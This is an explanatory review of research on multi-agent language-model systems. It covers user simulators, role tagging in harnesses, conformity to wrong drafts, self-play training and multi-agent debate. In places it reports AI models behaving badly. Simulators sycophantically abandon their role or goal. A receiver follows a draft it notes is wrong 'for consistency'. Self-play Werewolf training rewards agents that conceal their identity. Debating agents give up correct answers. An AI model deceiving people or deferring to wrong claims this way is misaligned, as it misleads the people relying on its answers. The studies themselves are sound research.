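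Shekkizhar and colleagues could not inspect the training data, but suggest that examples with only one question and one answer may teach a model to expect a new question after the user marker. In a small experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-2B on examples of good collaboration over several turns. Its follow-up rate on two of the benchmarks rose from 1–2% to 46–48%, although the training covered only the assistant's messages. Its math accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning toward the same goal avoided this loss, but raised the follow-up rate only to about 10%.

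### Training a model on users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained models to write as users. They started with WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 344,000 conversations for training. GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what each user wanted. The researchers then trained the models to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The models learned to write the opening message from the summary, and each later message from the summary and the conversation so far. They also learned to produce a special token after the assistant's last reply to end the conversation. A conversation with four user messages therefore supplies five training examples.

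They compared UserLM-8b, the larger of their two user language models, with assistant models told to act as users. The table gives rounded scores out of 100. Higher is better except in the second row.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 66 | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Words copied from the stated goal | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 15 | 1 | 64 | not measured |
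| Rated human-written by an AI-text detector | 0 | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| Keeping to the user's role | 80 | 39 | 94 | not measured |
| Keeping to the user's goal | 89 | 71 | 95 | not measured |

The last two tests are the most relevant to agreement between agents. The first tested whether GPT-4o, playing the user, would stay in its role. It asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o supplied one in 61% of cases. The second tested whether it would keep to its goal. The assistant said it could not answer and suggested a different topic, which GPT-4o accepted in 29% of cases. Naous and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a real user would usually insist on the original question.

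Their results support the claim that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulator, which is weaker than their conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators. They write that GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on only two of the six tests, but their table shows it ahead on three. An 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant also beat a 1-billion-parameter one on three tests, and several of the differences between those two models were negligible. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger comparison. Among its 31 simulators, general ability did not reliably predict similarity to people, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

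There is better evidence that assistant training interferes with playing the user. When Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model, its score from the AI-text detector fell from 80 to 57. It also ended conversations less accurately, though it kept to its role and goal slightly better.

### Why GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%

Naous and colleagues next had the simulators bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to GPT-4o, which always played the assistant, with ten conversations per task. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when a second copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the lower rate to UserLM-8b's more realistic behaviour.

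The separate results for programming and mathematics suggest that missing information is another reason for the lower scores. In programming, GPT-4o's score fell only from 70% to 63%. In mathematics, it fell from 85% to 46%, and UserLM-8b revealed on average only 76.5% of the information in the problem, compared with 97.1% for the GPT-4o simulator. The assistant needed all of that information to answer correctly, but often didn't get it. Real users leave things out too, but many would notice that an answer ignored part of their problem and supply the missing figure.

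The researchers also discarded UserLM-8b messages of more than 25 words, because these tended to reveal the whole problem, and prevented the model from ending the conversation. These restrictions account for some of the gradual, terse style that made the tasks harder. No people took part in this experiment, so nobody knows which of the two scores is closer to GPT-4o's performance with real users. The programming result is cleaner evidence because both simulators revealed a similar share of the information, although UserLM-8b still added its own demands in 45.5% of those conversations.

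### Comparisons with real people

Zhou and colleagues had people take the simulator's place in τ-bench, a test in which a service agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The 451 participants received the same 165 tasks as the simulators and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

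The simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, people planning trips, meals or courses mostly worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. That comparison is less strict, because people had a wider range of tasks and talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

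UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate people instead made the agent do worse than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulator that lowers an assistant's score is not necessarily more realistic. On an index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o and 76.0 for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. People compared with other people scored 92.7.

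Average success can also hide errors that cancel out. Researchers therefore sort tasks by difficulty and calculate a calibration error,

error = Σ *w*ᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|,

where *s*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the agent's success rates with simulated and human users at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the level's share of the tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds on 80% and 30% of them with simulated users, and on 70% and 40% with people. Both averages are 55%, but the calibration error is 10 points.

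In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They gave people in four countries 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39%. Chance probably explains part of the difference on the hardest tasks, because they were identified from only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth. Chance explains the drop from 60% to 39% less well, but with only three tasks at each level, a single unusual task can shift the result considerably.

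The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator can therefore represent some groups of users better than others, and an average over all users hides the difference.

The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures, but for 24.5% of those with people. With people, the user was more often the cause. A developer who studies only simulated failures might therefore work on how the agent carries out clear requests and overlook how it handles incomplete or confused ones.

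A score obtained with a cooperative simulated user measures how well an assistant works for somebody who explains the problem clearly and stays patient. Subtracting a fixed number of points won't give an estimate for real users, because the error varies with the task, the user and the simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the user, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of a few points between two assistants therefore means little if their developers used different simulators. Both human studies tested a single agent, so they don't show whether simulators would rank several agents in the same order as people would.

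Ratings from simulated users need the same caution. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate conversations that people had already rated. It rated the agent as much more human-like than people had, and it was more willing to use the agent again.

### Making a prompted assistant more like a user

Giving simulated users more detailed instructions has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. Some features moved closer to those of people, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues told simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the calibration error for the groups where it had been largest.

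*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* tries to change the model's internal states directly. The researchers took 720 real conversations and had a model, Qwen 3.5 9B, write two reflections on each, one from the user's perspective and one from the assistant's. They recorded the model's internal state at the start of each reflection and calculated

*v* = average of (*h*_user − *h*_assistant).

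Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction mostly removes its topic and leaves the difference between the roles. The result, *v*, is the user role vector. To steer the model, the researchers added this vector to its internal state *h* at one layer as the model processed each token:

*h*_new = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

With α = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the original state. A negative α would push the model toward the assistant role. An assistant model wrote the reflections for both roles, so the vector reflects how that model portrays users, which may differ from how users behave.

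Steering made requests shorter, more casual and less detailed. Thirty people rated how user-like the requests were on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at α = 0.3. But with stronger steering, the model took more of its wording from the goal in the prompt, so some of the apparent terseness came from copying.

The researchers then had the model play a student in a tutoring session, where the distortions were clearest. The table compares the model's messages with those of real students.

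| Share of messages containing | Real students | No steering | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

With steering, the simulated students misunderstood things about as often as real students, but they showed too much doubt, made too many mistakes, and asked almost as many excess questions as before. An AI judge found that their writing style became more like the real student's, but their way of working through the problem did not. When the prompt also described a particular student's writing style, strong steering made the match worse. Steering seems to push every simulated user toward the same general type.

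Steering also increased the share of conversations that the model would have abandoned early, from 48.4% to 66.8%, but did little to improve its predictions of when the real user had left. The vector can also measure how user-like a simulator's internal state is. This measure correlated moderately with similarity to real users (r = 0.43) and fell as conversations went on. A simulator may therefore sound convincing in its first message but respond more like an assistant later.

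Most of these results come from one 9-billion-parameter model, though some effects also appeared in a few others. AI judges supplied most of the scores, and the main multi-turn test was tutoring. The work shows that the model has an identifiable internal representation of the user's role, but steering the model along it by a fixed amount does not produce a realistic user.

### How simulated users and assistants influence each other

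For *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues ran 23,400 conversations between simulated users and assistants. Some of the assistants had sycophantic instructions to put the user's comfort first and go along with the user. The researchers counted messages that treated either party as having thoughts, feelings or wishes, including questions such as "What do you think?", but did not measure agreement.

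The sycophantic instructions raised by 15.2 percentage points the share of messages in which the assistant presented itself as having a mind. The share in which the simulated user treated the assistant that way rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Yan and colleagues warn against concluding that sycophantic assistants are safe for people. They cite an earlier study in which the assistant's characteristics affected human participants much more than simulated ones.

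The assistant also followed the user more than the user followed the assistant. After a user message that attributed a mind to it, the assistant was 10.9 points more likely to describe itself that way, while the difference in the opposite direction was 2.1 points. Some of this asymmetry may be deference, but some is ordinary question and answer, because a request for an opinion invites a reply beginning "I think". The harness also gave the user a private goal and the first message, so the user set the direction of the conversation. The result therefore doesn't show that models defer to the user tag itself, which is the user–assistant bias that Pan and colleagues measured.

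The choice of user model again made a large difference. Simulated users attributed a mind to the assistant in 17.8% of messages when played by GPT-6-luna and in 52.9% when played by OSim-8B, a model trained to simulate people. Across assistant models, the figure varied only from 32.2% to 35.4%. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised it by 24 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and by 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. A researcher who used only one user model could have reported a strong effect or almost none, depending on the model.

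### When a prompted assistant is good enough

Prompted assistants remain popular as simulated users because human studies take a lot of time. The 146 participants in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* produced 2,124 conversations and each spent two to three hours on the study, roughly 300 to 440 hours in total. A developer who changes an assistant every week can't repeat that each time. A simulator can run the same tasks after every change, and it reduces the need for real users' private conversations.

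Simulators also give researchers control that a human study can't. Yan and colleagues could change one trait of the user and keep everything else the same. They could also pair distressed users with an assistant told not to direct them to other people for help, which would be unethical with real participants.

For some purposes, a prompted assistant is also accurate enough. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. UserLM-8b's error was 14.0. With GPT-4o as the user, the agent's success rates at each level of difficulty were close to those with people, even though GPT-4o's messages were much longer and politer. That may be enough to test whether an agent can complete a booking when the customer states the request clearly, and an agent that fails with such an easy customer has a fault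 worth fixing.

An assistant model playing the user is not enough for tests that depend on what a cooperative simulator leaves out, such as whether an assistant copes with an impatient customer, or for tests of whether an assistant's flattery changes a person's mind. For claims about real users, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators, then giving people a smaller set that covers easy and hard tasks in every domain. Developers should then report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

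## How messages are stored and passed between agents

In the two-history loop, the harness stores every message twice, under opposite tags. Some harnesses keep one transcript and paste it into every agent's input, so the tags can't be correct for both agents. If the transcript tags the buyer's messages as user and the seller's as assistant, the tags are correct for the seller. But the model playing the buyer also writes after the assistant marker, so the seller's messages are tagged as its own, and it may continue writing as the seller.

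### A neutral record and a view for each agent

Luo and Laban (2026) propose a remedy called egocentric context projection in *SPASM*, a framework for generating conversations between a responder and a client with an invented persona. The harness stores each message once, with the speaker's name and no role tag. Just before it calls an agent, it presents the conversation from that agent's point of view.

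After *t* messages, the neutral record is

H = (u₁, …, uₜ), with uₖ = (sₖ, cₖ),

where sₖ is the speaker of message *k* and cₖ its content. For each agent *i*, a function φᵢ replaces the speaker's name with a relation to that agent. It returns SELF if the speaker is *i* and PARTNER otherwise. The agent's view is then

Cᵢ = ((φᵢ(s₁), c₁), …, (φᵢ(sₜ), cₜ)).

Only the labels of the messages change, not their content or order. If the harness writes SELF as the assistant tag and PARTNER as the user tag, the view is identical to the agent's history in the two-history loop. But here a rule produces the labels from a single record, which prevents the error of copying a message without switching its tag.

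Luo and Laban compared this method with a baseline that gave the client an ordinary role-labelled transcript. They kept the personas, models and speaking order the same, and ran three conversations of up to 20 messages for each of 50 personas.

One outcome was drift, the extent to which the client's account of itself changed. Before the conversation, the researchers asked the client what values guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. They repeated the questions during the conversation in separate calls, so that the answers never became part of it. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. With A₀ as the answer before the conversation and Aₜ as the answer at turn *t*,

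drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)),

where E is the embedding model and cos the cosine similarity. If the similarity between the two answers is 0.85, the drift is 0.15. The measure can range from 0 to 2. The table shows how much the new method changed the drift when the same model played both parts.

| Question about | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | −0.024 | −0.036 | −0.032 |
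| Coping with stress | −0.042 | −0.031 | −0.032 |
| Motivation | −0.031 | −0.006 | −0.008 |

All the reductions were statistically significant except DeepSeek's on motivation, but most were modest, and the largest was three quarters of a standard deviation. The measure also doesn't distinguish a lost persona from a reasonable change of mind, since a client who has just received good advice might describe its worries differently.

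The effect on echoing, where an agent drops its assigned role and mirrors its partner, was much larger. Human annotators found the following rates with the ordinary transcript.

| Client | GPT-4o-mini as responder | DeepSeek-V3.2 as responder | Qwen-Plus as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With egocentric context projection, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine combinations, although an AI judge flagged 3–24% of those conversations. The annotators had agreed with about 97% of the same judge's flags in the baseline, so it is odd that they rejected all of them here, and the true rate may be somewhat above zero. Even by the judge's count, echoing between two copies of GPT-4o-mini fell from 76% to 7%.

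One baseline conversation suggests why. A client who had asked for help with financial planning soon asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" A model that reads the responder's advice as its own earlier messages would probably keep giving advice. The experiment therefore shows how much damage mismatched labels can do. A harness that already keeps a correct history for each agent should gain much less from the method.

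### Three agents and five messages

A third agent creates a new difficulty, because chat templates offer only the user and assistant tags for participants. Luo and Laban suggest giving each partner a separate label or grouping all the others under one, but they tested only two agents. To see what this involves, suppose that a mechanic joins the bicycle sale and the neutral record contains five messages:

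1. The buyer offers $80.
2. The seller asks for $120.
3. The mechanic reports that the brakes need $20 of work.
4. The buyer offers $95.
5. The seller asks for $100.

For the buyer, φ turns the five speakers into SELF, PARTNER (seller), PARTNER (mechanic), SELF and PARTNER (seller). The harness then writes SELF as assistant and every partner as user, puts the partner's name before the message, and joins neighbouring user messages. The three agents receive these inputs:

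| Tag | Buyer's input | Seller's input | Mechanic's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| system | Instructions to buy cheaply | Instructions to sell dear | Instructions to assess the bicycle |
| user | Opener from the harness | Buyer: offers $80 | Buyer: offers $80. Seller: asks for $120 |
| assistant | Offers $80 | Asks for $120 | Reports the brakes |
| user | Seller: asks for $120. Mechanic: reports the brakes | Mechanic: reports the brakes. Buyer: offers $95 | Buyer: offers $95. Seller: asks for $100 |
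| assistant | Offers $95 | Asks for $100 | The mechanic writes next |
| user | Seller: asks for $100 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

When *n* agents speak in a fixed order, each receives *n* − 1 messages from the others between its own turns. If the harness doesn't join these into a single message, other software may, as Anthropic's interface does. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, has a function called *merge_message_runs* that joins them on request, with a line break between them by default. If the messages don't include the speakers' names, the seller's price and the mechanic's report would then look like the words of one person.

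Keeping the messages separate avoids this, but not every model accepts it. A template for a Gemma model on Hugging Face raises an error unless user and assistant messages alternate. In *Problem with Gemma3 and vLLM*, a developer describes getting this error when the model failed to reply and the person wrote again. The mechanic's input would cause the same error immediately because it starts with two user messages.

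*Is ChatGPT a Good Multi-Party Conversation Solver?* (2023) identified speakers by putting their name and a colon before each message, and in one version also stated which earlier message that message answered. The names have to be distinct, and AG2, a framework for conversations among several agents, does not start a group chat if any names are duplicated.

An agent's name can also influence the model reading its message. "Mechanic" suggests expertise, and the models Shapira and colleagues tested gave more weight to a claim from a credible source. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how opinions in groups of agents become more alike, therefore identifies the other agents only by number and hides their roles and stances. This suits an experiment on conformity, but the buyer in the bicycle sale needs to know which of the other agents inspected the brakes.

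### What the harness passes on

In the setups described so far, every agent receives the whole conversation. Many harnesses pass on less, partly to save tokens and partly to control what agents learn about each other. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, an agent sees only its own last text and those of its neighbours. Each agent also declares a stance and a confidence level, but the harness only logs these. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), agents carry over only summaries of earlier turns. *MASBench* (2026) includes a protocol that passes on the part of a reply inside a marked message block and keeps the agent's reasoning private.

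A summary or a selection can leave out what the next agent needs. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) measured this with a task in which agents had to report on a meeting without leaking secrets or omitting public information; either counted as an error. GPT-4o working alone made errors in 26.3% of cases. Three GPT-4o agents did best, with 17.5%, when earlier agents marked the private information and the last agent did not see the original transcript. The weaker LLaMA model did better when the last agent saw the transcript, because it omitted far more public information without it.

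Passing on every message doesn't help if agents fail to mention what they know. *Consilience* (2026) tested groups in which each agent held part of the evidence. When agents spoke in a fixed order, they averaged 26% accuracy. With a controller that decided which evidence to request, whom to ask and when to stop, the best version reached 83%. When such a group agrees on a wrong answer, the cause may therefore be missing facts more than deference. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) offers a way to separate these causes. Its agents choose which private facts to send, and a relay copies the values unchanged, so a sender can withhold a fact but not distort it.

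The harness also determines who receives each message. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), in which agents assess policies on behalf of different stakeholders, compared three arrangements over 20 rounds. It used Qwen2.5-72B and 20 policies, and scored the answers by macro-F1, which gives every answer category equal weight. The agents scored 0.735 before they communicated.

| Who reads what | Change in score by round 10 | Answers changed by round 20 |
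|---|---|---|
| Senders choose recipients | −0.09 | 15% |
| Every agent reads all answers | −0.04 | 17% |
| Agents read only opposing answers, then rebut or concede | about 0 | 4% |

The last arrangement kept its score because agents hardly ever changed their answers, so the score isn't evidence that they corrected each other's mistakes. Twenty policies are also too few for a firm ranking. In a larger run with 151 policies, sending messages to chosen recipients raised Qwen's accuracy from 61.5% to 64.5%, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.614 to 0.604.

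### Who speaks, and when

Agents can take turns, or they can all write at once and see each other's messages only in the next round. As the example of the bicycle's colour showed, this choice can determine whether two deferential agents agree.

Whether agents speak in turn or simultaneously also affects how long a rollout takes. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) gives the number of steps in a sequential conversation as the number of agents times the number of rounds. Five agents who speak in turn for four rounds need 20 steps. If they speak simultaneously, they need only four, although the harness still makes 20 model calls. With a limit of 12 steps, the five sequential agents would get only two or three turns each.

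Speaking order can give some agents an advantage. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three agents planned a trip together, and the researchers ran each of 50 meetings three times so that every agent took every position. When the agents' preferences were compatible, position made no significant difference. When preferences conflicted, the other agents accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first. Later speakers already had information about everyone's preferences, while most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had requested that information. Someone reading only one transcript might mistake the last agent's extra information for greater persuasiveness.

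Rotating the positions, as these researchers did, is the safest remedy. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* chose the first speaker at random but kept the order within each round fixed, and acknowledges that some order effects may remain. Turn limits can also introduce an imbalance. In an example from Microsoft's Agent Framework, a writer and a reviewer alternate, with a limit of five turns. If the writer starts, it speaks three times and the reviewer twice, so nobody reviews the final version.

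A model can also choose the next speaker. *Multi-Party Chat* (2023) trained one model to write a character's name followed by that character's words. If the name belongs to a person or another agent, the model stops generating and waits. In such a system, an agent may seldom object because it is seldom chosen to speak.

### How often a wrong message overturns a right answer

A partner's wrong answer can still mislead an agent when messages are correctly labeled and turns are fair. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest case, in which one agent drafts an answer and another, the receiver, gives the final one. The receiver also had the evidence it needed, such as text passages or a database description. They gave five receivers 750 questions, both with the draft and with a neutral placeholder instead of it. They counted a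 question as one the receiver could solve alone if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the draft.

There were 2,667 such cases across the five receivers, and the draft turned 297 of them (11.1%) into wrong answers. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries. In 77 of the 82 reversals examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the draft.

The paper's abstract presents the 32% as the effect of incorrect messages, but the calculation also includes questions on which the draft was right, so these figures understate the risk from a wrong draft. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and received the drafts, 92 of the drafted database queries were wrong. The receiver got 17 of these questions right without the draft, but got 11 of those 17 wrong after reading it.

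Gong and colleagues tested whether the receiver was deferring to a colleague by changing how the prompt described the draft. They used questions that the receiver had answered correctly alone and for which the draft contained a wrong answer, 64 each for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 and 70 for Kimi K2.6. The table shows how many right answers each model gave up.

| Description of the draft | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
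|---|---|---|---|
| No draft shown | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| From a teammate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| From an unverified tool | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| No source given | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| From a teammate, but the evidence takes precedence | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

None of the differences between the four descriptions was statistically significant. For Kimi, there were too few reversals to rule out a real difference. For the other two models, most pairs of descriptions were equivalent to within five percentage points. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by keeping a suggested answer in the prompt and removing the speaker.

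Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found that the source of a claim mattered a good deal. One possible reason is that their sources differed more in credibility, from a friend to a textbook. Another is that the drafts in Gong and colleagues' study included several steps of reasoning, which a receiver can follow regardless of who wrote them. Gong and colleagues also varied only the wording of the prompt, so they did not test the effect of moving the draft from the user tag to the assistant tag.

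A second look at the question does not explain the reversals. When both versions of the test included a review step, GPT-4o-mini still lost 34 right answers after reading a wrong draft and gained only five. Receivers also gave up answers they had committed to before seeing the draft, so seeing the draft first was not the cause either. Asking agents for independent answers before they talk therefore gives a useful record of what they thought, but it doesn't make them keep those answers.

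The draft's conclusion alone could affect the model's answer. In drafts that were originally correct, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. This made GPT-4o-mini abandon 12 of 48 right answers on one set of questions that required combining several passages, but only one of 33 on database queries.

Some receivers pointed out the problem but followed the draft anyway. One question was which of two film directors was from the United States. According to the evidence, Wayne Wang was born in Hong Kong and W. D. Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then chose Wang too, "for consistency".

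When the receiver had its own evidence, the average effect of a draft was close to zero (−0.6 percentage points), because the help from right drafts offset the harm from wrong ones. That harm is therefore not enough reason for agents to stop passing on drafts. A wrong draft can also help a receiver that would have failed alone. On one set of questions, Kimi K2.6's wrong drafts helped in 22 cases, and in 86% of these the right answer appeared somewhere in its reasoning.

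Filtering drafts helps only if the filter is accurate enough. Gong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro flag suspicious drafts and withheld them from the receiver. On the database queries, 92% of its flags were correct and accuracy rose from 40% to 46%. On a set of questions where most drafts were right, only 35% of its flags were correct and the score fell slightly, from 74.2 to 73.0. They estimate that to avoid lowering the score, a filter needs to be right about 66% of the time on the first set and 94% on the second.

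The receivers had perfect evidence, every question had a definite answer, and each receiver read one message. In a longer conversation, the receiver could question the draft, but its own mistakes would also reach the sender.

### Training one model in every role

In self-play training, a single model plays all the participants and learns from how the conversation turns out. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, generate each rollout as follows:

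1. The harness starts a shared history, c₀, with a description of the scene and gives each of the *n* participants a role, pᵢ.
2. It calls the same model *n* times on the current history, each time with a different role. Participant *i* writes yᵢ = f(cₜ, pᵢ), where f is the model.
3. It adds all *n* messages to the history, so that cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ {y₁, …, yₙ}, where ⊕ means joining the texts.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the participants finish, somebody leaves or they reach the turn limit.
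5. It gives each participant a reward for the whole conversation and uses all their messages to update the one model.

All participants send their messages at the same time, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a simplification. The participants also read the same message history, and the role prompt specifies which of them the model is playing. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether giving each participant a separate view would improve training.

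The reward comes only at the end, so the method needs a way to estimate which messages contributed to it. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares several independent attempts at the same prompt. This comparison would make no sense here because participants in a conversation influence each other. Jiang and colleagues instead train a second component to estimate how well the conversation is going. They assign credit first to whole turns and then to the tokens within each turn, which makes training on long conversations more stable.

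Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on social scenes in which two people often want incompatible things, such as a higher and a lower price. GPT-5 scored each participant on criteria including how far it achieved its goal and what happened to the relationship. When the same model plays both sides, one participant's gain is often the other's loss, so average scores can't show much progress. They therefore had the trained model talk to the original one in 100 conversations. The trained model did better, with an especially clear improvement in its willingness to compromise.

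Jiang and colleagues describe this as collaboration emerging under competition. But they note that the judge gave partial credit for partly achieved goals, so compromise was rewarded. If two such models quickly agree on a price, the reward is as plausible an explanation as the user tag.

Behaviour differed when the researchers rewarded only the winning team in Werewolf, a game in which a few players hide their identity from the rest. Training Qwen3-4B this way raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%, and werewolves that survived had hidden their identity more often than those voted out. Other self-play systems, such as SPIRAL and MARSHAL, also train on competitive games.

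One team always wins Werewolf, however badly both play, so training can reward poor messages. The small models that Jiang and colleagues trained often repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages, and sometimes repeated other players' words. The researchers began with examples of good play, used GPT-5 to withhold the reward from such turns, and stopped training when quality fell. They report that training easily failed without these measures.

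## Why debating agents give up correct answers

Gong and colleagues tested what happens when one agent reads one draft. In multi-agent debate, several agents read each other's answers over several rounds, and in each round an agent can lose a right answer or pick one up. A debate usually runs like this:

1. The harness sends every agent the same question, and each agent answers alone.
2. It sends each agent the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, together with the agent's own previous answer.
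3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may be the same as before.
4. The harness repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer. In some versions a judge, which is another agent, reads the debate and picks one of the debaters' answers instead.

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues reported that debate between agents made language models better at arithmetic and strategic reasoning. They hoped that agents would notice each other's mistakes and so move toward the right answer.

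The prompt for the exchange itself encourages agents to change their answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) used a prompt that presents the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice" and asks for "an updated answer". Such wording affects an agent even when it sees no other agent's answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed GPT-4o its own earlier answers to 198 difficult science questions. It changed 8.8% of those answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

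### Counting the answers gained and lost

Debate can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before the debate, *g* the rate at which wrong answers become right, and *l* the rate at which right answers become wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *l*.

Suppose that 70% of the answers are right at the start, and that the debate loses 10% of the right answers and corrects 15% of the wrong ones. It gains 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5 points and loses 0.70 × 0.10 = 7 points, so accuracy falls to 67.5%. Each wrong answer is more likely to change than each right one, but there are more right answers to lose. To keep accuracy from falling, the debate would have to correct about 23% of the wrong answers. If 90% of the answers were right at the start, it would have to correct 90% of the wrong ones. Debate can therefore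 help most on questions that agents often get wrong.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) describes debates between three copies of the model GLM-4.6 on 200 multiple-choice questions. During the debates, six correct majorities became wrong and five wrong ones became correct, so the number of correct majorities fell only from 152 to 151.

The number of changed answers is no better as a guide. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate (71% and 73%), but Llama's correct majorities became wrong about four times as often (8.5% against 2.2%). Agents also change many answers without any influence from the others. Hao and colleagues took 1,040 questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. The copies changed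 37% of their answers, compared with 51% when they saw the others' reasoning. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested eleven frontier models with objections to their answers, also concludes that such rates mean little without a matched run in which nobody objects and a count of how many changes were for the better.

### Teams in which the stronger model has the majority

Wynn and colleagues tested whether a majority of stronger agents protects a team. They formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which they had ranked from strongest to weakest by testing each model alone. The teams debated for two rounds on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), with 100 questions per test and five repetitions. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after the debate for five of the ten teams.

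| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of ten teams and three tests. Where GPT-4o-mini had the majority, the losses were at most 2.2 points, with standard errors of up to about three points, so chance could explain them. The evidence is clearer for teams in which Llama outnumbered Mistral, because they lost seven to eight points on every test. A team of three Llamas lost about four points, so adding the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the loss.

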